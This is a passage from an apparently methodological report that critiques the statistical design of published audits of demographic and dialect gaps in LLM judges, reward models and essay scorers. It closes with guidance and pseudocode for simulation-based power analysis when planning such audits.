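The two papers nearly agree about gender. For politeness, Sun and colleagues estimate −0.065 and Schäfer and colleagues estimate −0.05, but only the first is significant, because its standard error is less than half as large. A little of the difference in standard errors arises because Schäfer and colleagues used fewer than half of the available ratings. Most of their standard error comes from differences between raters (author's calculation from the published variances), which Sun and colleagues' regression ignores. With a standard error of 0.03, the estimate of −0.065 would be only just significant, and the smaller gender gaps that Sun and colleagues report for four other models would not be significant.

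The results for Asian raters differ much more. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 was farther from Asian raters than from White raters on both tasks. Schäfer and colleagues found no significant gap on either task, and their estimate for politeness has the opposite sign. The studies used different models and prompts, but unequal numbers of raters probably explain much of the disagreement.

All 1,500 comments had ratings from White people, but only 1,003 had ratings from Black people and 708 from Asian people. Among the comments each group rated, the average number of ratings per comment was more than six from White people, about 1.6 from Black people and 1.3 from Asian people (author's estimates). The smaller groups' average ratings are therefore much noisier and vary more across comments, with standard deviations of 1.27 for Black and 1.15 for Asian raters, compared with 0.79 for White raters.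 If the groups had the same opinions and POPQUORN's overall α of 0.29 applied to all of them, rater numbers alone would produce standard deviations of about 0.79 for White, 1.12 for Black and 1.17 for Asian raters (author's calculation).

Noisy averages lie farther from any prediction. If a model's predictions differed from every group's true averages with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, they would lie on average about 0.72 points from the observed White averages, 0.96 from the Black averages and 1.00 from the Asian averages (author's rough calculation, assuming normal distributions). Differences in the number of raters could therefore create gaps of 0.24 and 0.27 points even if the model agreed equally well with every group. The gaps Sun and colleagues report for GPT-4 on offensiveness are both about 0.22.

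Omitting a rater effect also makes Sun and colleagues' standard errors too small. About 34 Black and 207 White people rated the comments, and Schäfer and colleagues estimate that raters' average distances from GPT-4o have a standard deviation of 0.23 points. At that level of variation, the choice of raters adds a standard error of about 0.043 to the Black–White gap, more than the total of 0.031 that Sun and colleagues report. When the two standard errors are combined, a gap must exceed about 0.10 points to be significant. Only three of the six models that were significantly further from Black raters on offensiveness have gaps that large (author's calculations). A seventh model, Tulu2-7B, was significantly closer to Black raters, which contradicts the paper's statement that all nine models were closer to White raters on both tasks.

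### What the better design supports

Schäfer and colleagues' comparison with individual ratings avoids the bias from unequal numbers, so their Black–White gap is more credible. Occhipinti and colleagues found that the racial gaps of instruct models remained after density matching, which supports the same conclusion. The gap was 0.22 points for GPT-4o and 0.19 for Claude on offensiveness, and 0.14 and 0.15 on politeness.

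Part of this gap may arise because Black raters gave the comments a higher average offensiveness score (2.10) than White raters did (1.87). A model that usually scores comments as less offensive than both groups do would be about 0.23 points farther from Black raters for this reason alone, even if it ranked the comments equally well for both groups. The gap would still matter for a moderation system that removes comments above a fixed score.

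Each of the four regressions estimates 17 demographic effects, for a total of 68, and the paper does not correct for multiple tests. Thirteen effects are significant at the 5% level, compared with the three or four that chance would produce. The Black–White gap for GPT-4o on offensiveness would probably remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for all 68 tests, but the two gaps on politeness would not (calculated here from rounded estimates).

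Demographics explained between 1.2% and 1.6% of the variance in the distance between model and rater, and adding the effects of individual items and raters raised this to about 31%. The low share explained by demographics does not rule out a gap between groups that matters. Sun and colleagues do not report explained variance.

Age may have a larger effect than race. On offensiveness, both models' ratings were about 0.01 points farther from a rater's for each additional year of the rater's age, or about 0.4 points farther for a 65-year-old than for a 25-year-old. Because the published figure is rounded, the estimated 40-year difference could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

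For GPT-4o, the null result for gender rules out all but small gaps. The 95% intervals run from about −0.08 to 0.08 points on offensiveness and from −0.11 to 0.01 on politeness. The study had 80% power to detect a gender gap of about 0.11 points on offensiveness and 0.08 on politeness. Hispanic raters gave only 95 of the 4,500 offensiveness ratings, and the interval for their gap runs from about −0.38 to 0.16, so the lack of a significant result is very weak evidence that the gap is small (author's calculations).

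The finding on education is much weaker than it looks. On politeness, the models were 0.34 to 0.57 points farther from the ratings of people without a high school diploma than from those of the other educational groups, and seven of the eight differences are significant. But people without a diploma gave only 76 of the 11,151 ratings, and the standard errors suggest that these came from three or four people (author's estimate). All eight comparisons use these same few people as the reference group, so they are not independent evidence.

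Schäfer and colleagues also looked for a "default persona" by adding a rater's demographic profile to the prompt and measuring how far the prediction moved. GPT-4o's offensiveness scores moved by 0.29 points on average for non-binary profiles, compared with 0.18 for men and 0.20 for women. They took this as a sign that the model's default is closer to a man or a woman. But in a control experiment with irrelevant personal details, adding the star sign Cancer moved the scores by 0.29 points, the same as for non-binary profiles, and adding Gemini moved them by 0.21. The result for non-binary profiles comes from 124 ratings.

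### One gap across five datasets

A gap that appears in one dataset may reflect its particular raters. Alipour and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five datasets of offensive language and hate speech, with 219,359 ratings in total. They combined each group's ratings of a post both by rounded average and by majority vote. They directly compared each model's correlations with different groups, using Steiger's Z (a test for correlations that share a variable) with a Holm correction, and calculated bootstrap intervals for the differences.

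With rounded averages, both models agreed better with White raters than with Black raters in all five datasets, and all ten 95% intervals exclude zero. No other demographic difference was as consistent:

- Both models correlated better with women than with men in four datasets, but better with men in the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). The difference was significant only in SBIC and in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, where it had the opposite sign.
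- Both models correlated better with Hispanic than with White raters in SBIC, but worse in the other two datasets that include Hispanic raters.
- GPT-4o mini correlated better with Asian than with Black raters in three datasets, but worse in Measuring Hate Speech.

The next table gives the Black–White results for GPT-4o mini. The numbers of ratings per post are the author's estimates, which assume that each group's share of the ratings equals its published share of the dataset.

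| Dataset | Ratings per post, White and Black | Correlation, White and Black | Interval for the gap, rounded averages | Interval for the gap, majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 3.5 and 1.8 | 0.80 and 0.72 | 0.05 to 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1.9 and 0.2 | 0.47 and 0.42 | 0.04 to 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| NLPositionality | 9.2 and 1.1 | 0.66 and 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.34 | 0.01 to 0.31 |
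| POPQUORN | 6.4 and 1.1 | 0.67 and 0.42 | 0.19 to 0.29 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| SBIC | 2.0 and 0.1 | 0.59 and 0.45 | 0.09 to 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

The gap is largest in NLPositionality and POPQUORN, where the averages for White raters combine the most ratings. Attenuation would produce this pattern. In POPQUORN, the difference in rater numbers alone would lower a correlation of 0.67 with White raters to about 0.47 with Black raters, so it could account for about 0.20 of the reported gap of 0.25 (author's calculation). NLPositionality found almost equal correlations for GPT-4 on the same hate speech task.

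Majority votes shrink the gap in POPQUORN because they discard much of the precision that the averages for White raters gain from having more ratings. GPT-4o mini's correlation with White raters falls from 0.67 to about 0.56, while its correlation with Black raters stays near 0.43. The evidence for a gap is also less consistent across datasets with majority votes. Gemini's interval in NLPositionality runs from −0.03 to 0.27, and three of the other nine intervals have an end that rounds to zero.

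The bootstrap resamples ratings, so its intervals do not show how the gap might change with other raters. This matters most in SBIC, where 280 people gave 109,349 ratings, or about 390 each. If Black people made up 4% of the raters, as they did of the dataset, there were only about 11 Black raters. The narrow interval of 0.09 to 0.13 describes those 11 people much better than Black raters in general. They also rated only a small share of the posts, so part of the gap may come from which posts they saw.

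Alipour and colleagues then used a logistic regression to predict whether the model's label exactly matched each individual rating. Gender, ethnicity and the dataset together gave a pseudo-R², a rough equivalent of explained variance, of 0.015. The researchers then added the rating itself and three possible confounders, which raised it to 0.213:

- difficulty, based on how much people's labels for a post differ
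- sensitivity, based on whether a person rates a post as more offensive than others do
- agreement, based on how close a rating is to the average of the rater's own demographic group

The paper concludes that these three confounders explain much more of the variation than demographics, but the increase in explained variation is partly built in. All three are calculated from the same ratings that the regression predicts, and a rating close to everyone else's is easier to predict. The measure of agreement also depends on group size. If a post has only one Black rater, that person's rating is the group average, so the agreement is perfect by definition.

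In the regression, the gap against Black raters is much smaller than the correlations suggest. At 60% agreement, the published coefficients correspond to about 1.7 percentage points without the confounders and 2.8 with them. The gap against Asian raters is larger, at 4.2 and 3.0 points (author's calculations), even though it was less consistent in the correlations.

The regression has no term for the individual rater and treats all 219,359 ratings as independent. If raters' agreement rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the earlier examples, the standard error for gender would rise from about 0.009 to about 0.02 in log-odds. In the simpler model, the coefficient for women (−0.021) would then no longer be significant, and the coefficient for Black raters would be about two standard errors from zero (author's rough calculations). The analysis therefore gives moderate evidence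 of a small gap against Black raters, but the large gaps in NLPositionality and POPQUORN are probably exaggerated.

### The Ghost Annotator

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, used a different approach to ask which people a model resembles. They tested four small and medium-sized Llama and Qwen models on four datasets. Only D3code had enough people from different backgrounds to compare groups, so all the group results concern its raters. The method has four steps:

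1. Score each human rating by how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the label the person chose. The score is low if the model considered that label likely.
2. Summarize each rater by the three quartiles of these scores across the items they rated.
3. Summarize the model by the same quartiles, but only for items on which it predicted a label that no human had chosen. Lai and colleagues call this summary the ghost annotator.
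4. Rank all raters by their cosine similarity to the ghost annotator, and calculate what share of each demographic group is in the nearest quarter.

If demographics made no difference, about 25% of each group would be in the nearest quarter. Lai and colleagues compared the ten largest groups by age, gender and region, with 123 to 169 people each. Whichever of the other three datasets they used to build the ghost annotator, men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest share, at about 22%, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the highest, at about 29%. The results hardly changed across models and datasets. Lai and colleagues call this a robust pattern of misalignment and suggest that it comes from the models' training text.

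The differences are too small to support that conclusion. With 169 people, the 25% expected by chance has a standard error of 3.3 points, so 22% is only about one standard error below it. The highest and lowest groups differ by about 7 points, but if all ten groups were equally close to the model, random variation alone would produce an average gap of about 11 points (author's calculations).

The consistency across models adds little evidence, because all the comparisons use the same raters, as in Occhipinti and colleagues' study. The near-identical shares suggest that the 12 model-dataset combinations rank the raters in almost the same order, so they are closer to one independent result than to 12.

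The pattern was less stable when Lai and colleagues built the ghost annotator from D3code itself. The share of young men from Sub-Saharan Africa in the nearest quarter was 13% for one Llama model but 27% for the other. The 13% figure would remain significant after correcting for the 40 comparisons of groups and models on this dataset (author's calculation), but it applies to only one model.

Lai and colleagues compared their similarity scores with randomly generated and randomly shuffled ones, and found significant differences. This test shows that the scores as a whole are not random, but it does not compare one demographic group with another.

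Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of agreement, because it compares the proportions between the three quartiles and ignores their overall size. A rater with quartiles of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and one with quartiles of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 would have the same similarity to the ghost annotator, even though the model's predictions are much farther from the second rater's labels.

D3code has more than 120 people in each group, so it could support a much better audit. Counting only who falls in the nearest quarter discards most of the information about each person. An auditor could instead calculate each rater's agreement with the model, average it by group, and shuffle the group labels to test the differences, as Movva and colleagues did.

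### Which claims the designs could support

The verdicts in the table are the author's. The rater counts for POPQUORN and for the five datasets of Alipour and colleagues are estimates.

| Audit | Raters per group | Items | Test | Correction for multiple tests | Claim | Could the design support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | About 11 | 350 conversations | Shuffled group labels | 99% intervals for ten groups | The data cannot settle whether GPT-4 agrees better with some groups | Yes. The minimum detectable gap is about 0.13 |
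| Sun and colleagues | Offensiveness: 207 White, 34 Black, 21 Asian | 1,500 comments, 3,718 emails | Regression with item effects | None | Most models are closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters | No. Unequal rater numbers could produce gaps of this size |
| Sun and colleagues | Politeness: roughly 250 men and 250 women | 3,718 emails | Regression with item effects | None | Models are slightly closer to women on politeness | Doubtful. Without a rater effect, the standard errors are too small |
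| Schäfer and colleagues | Offensiveness: 207 White, 34 Black | 1,500 comments, 3,717 emails | Regression with item and rater effects | None | Models are closer to White raters than to Black raters | Yes for offensiveness, less clearly for politeness |
| Schäfer and colleagues | Offensiveness: about 130 men and 130 women | 1,500 comments, 3,717 emails | Regression with item and rater effects | None | Gender has no significant effect | Yes, as evidence against gaps of more than about 0.1 points |
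| Schäfer and colleagues | Three or four people without a high school diploma | 3,717 emails | Regression with item and rater effects | None | Models are farther from the least educated raters on politeness | No. The reference group is too small |
| Alipour and colleagues | About 11 to 670 Black raters per dataset | 299 to 44,232 posts per dataset | Steiger's Z and a bootstrap of ratings | Holm | Models agree better with White raters than with Black raters in all five datasets | Partly. A small gap is plausible, but rater numbers inflate the largest ones |
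| Lai and colleagues | 123 to 169 | 4,554 | No test between groups | None | Models are consistently misaligned with young men from Sub-Saharan Africa | No. Chance alone would produce larger differences |

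## Published audits that group the people or languages being judged

When the groups are writers, defendants, dialects or languages, auditors are usually limited more by the number of items with a human judgment than by the number of raters. An evaluator can score a hundred thousand answers, but developers may check it against only a few hundred human labels, which leaves few for each group. Other audits reuse existing judgments, such as essay marks or court sentences, and can be so large that even a trivial gap is statistically significant.

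### Thirty items per group

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to decide whether chatbots' responses broke rules for healthy social behavior, such as a ban on unsolicited flattery. To check the judge, six people labeled 90 responses, with a different pair labeling each batch of 30. The judge matched 86.7% of the human labels, and the two people in each pair agreed 88.9% of the time.

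The researchers did not design the check to support claims about languages or demographic groups, and they make none. But it shows how little support a validation set of this size could give such claims. The next table assumes that each batch came from a different language, that the judge agrees with 87% of labels in one language, and that each item has one human label (author's calculations, at 5% significance and 80% power).

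| Items per group | Smallest detectable fall from 87% agreement |
|---|---|
| 30 | 31 points |
| 100 | 16 points |
| 300 | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 4.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points |

A shortcut that uses the variance at 87% agreement for both groups puts the smallest detectable gap at about 25 percentage points for 30 items. The true figure is larger, because agreement varies more from sample to sample as it approaches 50%. Even with a threshold of 25 points, the audit would probably miss a judge that was wrong about twice as often in one language as in another.

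In the study, the judge's agreement with individual annotators ranged from 76.7% to 93.3%, a difference of 17 points. Even if the judge agreed equally well with all six annotators, chance alone would produce a difference of about 16 points between the highest and lowest rates when each is measured on 30 items (author's calculation).

In a second check, Huang and colleagues collected 20 responses for each of nine rules. Agreement ranged from 70% for flattery to 97.5% for fabricated personal information. With so few responses per rule, chance alone would produce a range of roughly 18 to 25 points (author's calculation), so the judge's ranking of easy and hard rules is uncertain.

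### One hundred items per tier of languages

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested how well language models preserve meaning in 29 languages. A model translated an English sentence into another language and back, and three LLM judges scored from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. They divided the languages into three tiers, from high-resource languages, which are well represented in models' training data, to low-resource ones.

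To validate the judges, three professional linguists scored 300 of these round trips, 100 from each tier. The table compares the three judges' average with the linguists' average.

| Tier | Languages in the sample | Correlation (95% interval) | Judges' average minus linguists' |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | German, Japanese, Arabic, Chinese | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.87) | −0.29 |
| Middle | Czech, Thai, Tamil, Khmer | 0.77 (0.68 to 0.83) | −0.35 |
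| Low-resource | Tagalog, Assamese, Tigrinya, Dzongkha | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.86) | 0.00 |

Burkert and colleagues conclude that agreement on low-resource languages is "no weaker" than on high-resource ones. The correlations are close, but 100 items per tier are too few to support that claim. By the Fisher transformation, a comparison of this size has 80% power only if the correlation drops from 0.80 on high-resource languages to about 0.60 on low-resource ones. Based on the published intervals, the low-resource correlation could be anywhere from 0.15 lower to 0.11 higher than the high-resource one. If both true correlations were 0.80, ruling out a drop of 0.10 or more would take about 235 items per tier (author's calculations).

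Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers compare two model settings using an equivalence test with a stated margin. They warn that such tests are underpowered with about 100 items, but they report none for the language tiers.

The last column of the table is better evidence of a gap. The judges scored high-resource round trips 0.29 points lower than the linguists did, but matched the linguists on average on low-resource ones. This 0.29-point difference between tiers is about 2.6 standard errors (author's estimate from the published average errors). The correlations do not reflect this difference in severity.

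The judges' overall harshness differs between language tiers, so it affects comparisons between languages, although Burkert and colleagues call it a constant offset that doesn't affect the ranking of models. The linguists' scores would have put the low-resource languages further behind than the judges' scores do, but only by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models average about 0.85 on that scale in European languages with plenty of training data and less than 0.35 in the languages with the least.

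The choice of items also affects the correlations. In each tier, the researchers took 25 round trips from each quarter of the judges' scale, even though most round trips score near the top. This widens the spread of scores, which raises the correlations, although the researchers describe it as a more stringent test. If the judges' scores varied half as much in ordinary use, with the same amount of disagreement, a correlation of 0.80 would fall to about 0.55 (author's calculation). The spread in ordinary use probably differs between tiers, so correlations that are equal in the balanced sample may differ in practice.

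### Essays grouped by the writer's race

Automated essay scoring has established limits for this kind of gap. The limits apply to the standardized mean difference, which is the average automated score minus the average human score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer of the testing organization ETS proposed that this difference not exceed 0.15 overall or 0.10 in any subgroup.

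Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, report this measure for a small language model that ETS researchers trained on 10,875 essays by US school students and tested on about 2,000 others. They also report quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. The intervals and typical errors in the table are this report's estimates.

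| Writers | Essays | Weighted kappa | Standardized difference (95% interval) | Standard deviation of human scores | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 98 | 0.806 | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.29) | 1.29 | 0.80 |
| Black | 366 | 0.808 | 0.15 (0.08 to 0.21) | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Hispanic | 537 | 0.811 | 0.17 (0.12 to 0.22) | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| Other | 106 | 0.808 | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.30) | 1.04 | 0.64 |
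| White | 894 | 0.836 | 0.15 (0.11 to 0.18) | 1.07 | 0.61 |

Every group, including White writers, exceeds the limit of 0.10. The model scores all groups too generously by a similar amount, so exceeding the limit here reflects a shared error rather than a gap between groups. The largest difference between two groups is 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.06.

A fixed limit also does not adjust for sample size. Even if a scorer treated a group exactly as humans do, the group's observed difference would exceed 0.10 in about 10% of audits with 98 essays and 36% of audits with 30, but almost never in audits with 894. If a group's true difference is zero, showing that it is within the limit takes about 310 essays (author's calculations, using the spread of errors in this audit).

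Badola and colleagues note that White writers have the most training essays, the highest kappa and the smallest standardized difference, and they say the model becomes biased toward features of White students' writing. The evidence for this is weak. White writers' kappa is about 0.03 higher than Asian writers', but the interval for that gap runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.10. Their advantage over the other four groups combined also falls just short of significance (author's calculations). Kappa barely changes among those four groups, even though their shares of the training data range from 4% to 28%.

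Kappa also depends on how much the scores vary within a group. If automated and human scores have the same average and spread, then

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared error) / (2 × variance of the scores)

Solving this for the average squared error and taking its square root gives the last column of the table. The model's errors are about as large for Black writers as for White writers, and kappa is lower for Black writers because their scores vary less. Asian writers' scores vary more, which should raise kappa, but their kappa is the lowest because the model's errors are larger. This gap of about 0.2 points in typical error would probably be significant, even though it comes from only 98 essays. It is a rough estimate that an auditor could check directly from the individual scores.

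An earlier ETS study of GPT-4o also found a difference for Asian American writers. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays in 2024 without showing it any graded examples. Its scores averaged 2.8 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.7 from human raters. GPT-4o scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than the human raters did, and White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower.

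This sample was probably large enough to establish a gap. If 4% of the essays came from Asian American students and the differences between GPT-4o and the human raters had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a gap of 0.2 points would have a standard error of about 0.035 (author's calculation). The gap is also large enough to matter, since it equals one extra point lost on every fifth essay.

The cause is less clear. Asian American students had the highest human scores, averaging 4.3, and GPT-4o gave few high marks. It awarded three 6s, compared with 732 from the human raters. If its scores rise by only two-thirds of a point for every point in the human score, a group averaging 4.3 would lose 0.2 points more than one averaging 3.7, whatever the writers' race (author's calculation). An auditor could separate this effect from an effect of race by comparing students from different groups whose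 essays are equally good, allowing for noise in the human scores. The students lose the points in either case, but if the compressed scale is the cause, the remedy is to correct the scale at the top.

### The same text in two dialects

Real essays differ in quality and subject as well as in the writer's background. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) held content constant by using two versions of the same text. They took 1,843 prompts from a public test set, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used a rule-based program to rewrite them in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. They then checked how often 17 reward models scored the preferred answer higher.

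All 17 models were less accurate on the AAL versions, by an average of 4 percentage points and a range of 1 to 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models by McNemar's test with a Holm correction.

The pairing makes the design sensitive. If a model's result changes on 10% of the prompts, 1,843 pairs can detect a drop of about 2 points in a single test, or 3 points with a strict correction for 17 tests. For a model with a drop of 4 points, the 95% interval would run from about 2.6 to 5.4 points (author's calculations). The paper's results table marks significant drops with asterisks but doesn't give intervals, which would be more useful. Four models have the same rounded drop of 2 points, but only one has an asterisk, so the five models without significant results are not necessarily fairer than the other 12.

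The main uncertainty is whether the original preferences still apply after translation. Nobody re-judged the AAL versions, and some of the original labels came from pairing a strong model's answer with a weaker one's instead of from human raters. If translation reversed the better answer in 7% of the pairs, that alone would produce an average drop of 4 points (author's calculation). Mire and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the preferences carry over, and earlier tests with AAL speakers partly support this assumption. In one, speakers gave the sound-based spelling changes 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so the drop may partly reflect awkward text and not the dialect itself. Adding prompts would not remove either problem, and having AAL speakers judge a few hundred of the translated pairs would help much more.

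In a second experiment, Mire and colleagues compared the scores each model gave to the mainstream English and AAL versions of the same text, and the results differed by the source of the text. On the machine-translated answers, every model preferred mainstream English, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models significantly preferred mainstream English, nine significantly preferred AAL, and two showed no significant preference. The human-written texts were mostly social media posts without a prompt, so the two sets differ in more than naturalness. Because the comparison uses no human judgments, it measures a rating difference, not an agreement gap.

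Some of the statistically significant preferences are tiny. One model favored mainstream English by 0.05 standard deviations. If this refers to the standard deviation of the within-pair differences, the mainstream version scored higher in about 52% of pairs (author's calculation).

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that reward models scored isolated words found only in African American English higher than words found only in standard English, but on full reasoning problems the penalty for dialect varied with the task and the model. A gap measured on one set of texts therefore may not apply to another, even if the sample is large. Yang also found that a model designed to compare meanings rated dialect versions as very similar to the originals. This supports the claim that translation preserves meaning in general, but it does not show that the better of two answers is still better after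 translation.

### Changing one fact in a court case

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, applied a similar method to criminal sentencing in China. They started with 1,100 court documents and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the trial was broadcast online. There were 65 such details, called labels, with 161 possible values, which produced 177,100 versions. The researchers asked 16 language models to sentence the defendants and looked for three kinds of unfairness:

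- Inconsistency is how often the sentence changes when a label changes.
- Bias is a systematic shift toward longer or shorter sentences for one value of a label.
- Imbalanced inaccuracy is a difference between values in how far the model's sentence lies from the real court's sentence.

The last of these is an agreement gap. To measure it, Hu and colleagues take the absolute difference in months between the model's sentence and the real one, and fit a regression:

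absolute error = effect of the case + effect of the label value + residual

The case effect removes everything that versions of a case share, so the analysis compares versions of the same case. The standard errors allow for correlation among those versions.

Imbalanced inaccuracy may not measure what its name suggests. Every version of a case is compared with the same real sentence, the one the court gave the actual defendant. Suppose a man received 36 months, and the model gives him 60 months and an otherwise identical woman 54. The errors are 24 and 18 months, so the gap in error is 6 months, the same as the gap in the model's sentences. Whenever a model is too harsh in both versions, imbalanced inaccuracy therefore measures the same thing as bias. The models were usually too harsh, with an average error of about 65 months, which probably explains part of the correlation that Hu and colleagues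 found between the two measures. To learn whether a model predicts courts' decisions less accurately for women, an auditor would need enough real cases with female defendants.

Of the 161 values, 65 are reference values, leaving 96 tests per model. Hu and colleagues run each test at uncorrected thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1, then use a binomial test to check whether a model has more significant results than chance would produce. At the 0.05 threshold, chance would produce about five significant results, and a model needs ten for the binomial test to be significant (author's calculation). With the models set to minimize randomness, 14 of 15 had significant bias, and 14 of 15 had significant imbalanced inaccuracy.

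The binomial test can show that a model has some real gaps, but not which gaps are real. It also assumes that the 96 results are independent, although they all come from the same cases and the values of each label are compared with the same reference. If the results had a pairwise correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation of the number of false positives would rise from 2.1 to 5.1, and ten significant results would no longer be unusual (author's calculation).

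Counting significant results also mixes up the size of a bias with the precision of its estimate. Hu and colleagues found fewer biased labels in models whose prison sentences were more random, and more in models that predicted real sentences more accurately. They suggest that models become more biased as they learn from real judgments. But random variation increases the standard error, so a less random model would have more significant results even if its bias were the same size. Comparing the average shift in months, with confidence intervals, would help distinguish these explanations.

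### Arguing for a margin

The sentencing audit can detect very small shifts. On average, changing a label altered the sentence in somewhat more than 15% of documents. If 15% of sentences changed by 12 months in either direction, 1,100 cases would be enough to detect an average shift of about 0.4 months (author's calculation). Statistical significance alone therefore cannot support the paper's conclusion that the unfairness is severe.

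Burkert and colleagues checked whether each of their three LLM judges favored translations by models from its own company, by comparing its scores with those of the other two judges. With about 240,000 round trips (author's count), they found an advantage of 0.025 points on the five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.021 to 0.028. The advantage is highly statistically significant, but they argue that it hardly matters. Averaging the three judges reduces it to about 0.01 points, while the scores of the models they tested span about 1.7 points on the harder sentences.

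That argument works for comparing models whose scores are far apart, but not for two nearly tied models, because 0.01 points could change which one ranks higher. The margin therefore has to be chosen to suit the decision that depends on the evaluator.

A small average shift can also hide a serious effect on a few people. An average increase of 0.4 months could mean that every defendant serves 12 more days, or that one in 30 serves an extra year and the rest see no change. An auditor of sentencing should therefore set a margin for the share of sentences that change substantially, as well as for the average.

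## Planning an audit before collecting ratings

Closed-form formulas give the sample size for simple designs, but most audits have several groups, raters who each judge many items, a correction for multiple tests and sometimes a hierarchical model. An auditor can estimate the power of such a design by simulating it many times before recruiting anyone.

### Power analysis by simulation

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* sets out a general procedure: generate many datasets that contain a known effect, run the planned test on each, and count how often it finds the effect in the right direction. For an audit of rater groups, the steps are:

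1. Fix the smallest gap that would matter in practice.
2. Estimate the variance components for raters, items and group-by-item effects from a pilot or from similar existing data.
3. Choose a number of items, N, and a number of raters per group, R.
4. Draw new raters and new items at random and simulate their ratings.
5. Run the planned test with its correction for multiple comparisons.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at least 1,000 times. The share of simulated audits that detect the gap is the power.
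7. Vary N and R, and choose the cheapest design that reaches 80%.

In pseudocode, for four groups in which the evaluator agrees less with group B:

```
power(N, R):
    hits = 0
    repeat 1,000 times:
        v = N random item effects, shared by all groups
        for each group g:
            u = R random rater effects
            w = N random group-by-item effects
            for each rater r and item i:
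                p = inverse_logit(a[g] + u[r] + v[i] + w[i])
                match[g, r, i] = 1 with probability p, else 0
        pvalues = planned_test(match), for all six pairs of groups
        adjusted = holm(pvalues)
        if adjusted[A, B] < 0.05 and B has the lower agreement:
            hits = hits + 1
    return hits / 1,000
```

The auditor sets a[g] so that average agreement is 80% in group B and 85% in the others. The simulation draws new raters in each repetition because reusing the same raters would leave out the variation between them and overstate the power. With 1,000 repetitions, the estimated power is accurate to about 2.5 percentage points (author's calculation).

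The auditor should also run the simulation with no gap in any group. If more than about 5% of these simulated audits produce a significant result, the planned test is wrong for the data, most often because it ignores differences between raters.

### A worked plan for four rater groups

Suppose an auditor wants 80% power to detect a 5-point gap between any two of four rater groups. All raters rate the same comments, and the auditor tests all six pairs. The table gives the number of raters needed in each group if raters' agreement rates have a standard deviation of 4 or 8 points. These illustrative figures are this report's own calculations, using the variance formula for rater groups, the same group-by-item and residual variances as in the earlier examples, and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/6. They are a starting point for the simulation, which will probably show that each group needs about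 two more raters, because the formula assumes large samples.

| Items per rater | Items in total | Raters per group, SD 4 points | Total ratings | Raters per group, SD 8 points | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 48 | 19,200 | 137 | 54,800 |
| 200 | 200 | 27 | 21,600 | 88 | 70,400 |
| 500 | 500 | 20 | 40,000 | 71 | 142,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 18 | 72,000 | 67 | 268,000 |
| 100, in ten teams | 1,000 | 27 | 10,800 | 76 | 30,400 |

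The last row splits each group's raters into ten teams, as in the earlier example, and is the cheapest design in both cases. In the first four rows, the number of raters levels off near the minimum of about 16 or 62 per group.

The assumption about rater variation matters more than anything else in the table. If an auditor plans for a standard deviation of 4 points and recruits 27 raters per group for 200 comments, but the true standard deviation is 8 points, the audit's power is about 30% (author's calculation).

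### How far to trust a pilot

A pilot estimates rater variation from a few people, so the estimate is uncertain. Suppose 20 pilot raters show a standard deviation of 8 points. Even if the pilot measured each person's agreement rate perfectly, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from 6.1 to 11.7 points. With 200 comments, the audit could therefore need from 54 to 180 raters per group. With 70 pilot raters, the range narrows to 67 to 124 (author's calculations).

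*Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, a simulation study of pilot trials in medicine, recommends a pilot of at least 70 people in total to estimate a standard deviation. It also found that studies planned from pilot estimates tend to be underpowered. Planning for 90% power partly protects against this. With a pilot of at least 20 people, the true power was then at least 80% in about three-quarters of cases.

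Another safeguard is to plan with a pessimistic estimate of the standard deviation. The trial protocol *Interactive Internet-Based Motivational Interviewing Training for HIV Counseling Support Staff* bases its future sample size on the upper 90% confidence limit of the pilot's standard deviation. For the 20 pilot raters, that limit is 10.2 points, which raises the requirement from 88 raters per group to 139 (author's calculation). Recruiting the extra raters is expensive, but it reduces the risk of spending the whole budget on an inconclusive audit.

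An auditor can also test how stable the planning procedure is by simulating it repeatedly. *Accuracy in parameter estimation and simulation approaches for sample-size planning* simulated 100 researchers who each drew a pilot sample from the same population and used it to calculate a sample size. The more their results differ, the less an auditor should rely on any one pilot of the size they used.

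Pilots are even less useful for estimating the gap. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* recommends pilots for trying out a procedure but argues that they are too small to give valid effect sizes. If 20 raters per group judged 50 comments and the true gap were 5 points, 95% of such pilots would show a gap between about −1 and 11 points (author's calculation, with the 8-point standard deviation). An auditor who saw no gap in such a pilot might cancel a worthwhile audit.

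### Why power calculated afterward adds nothing

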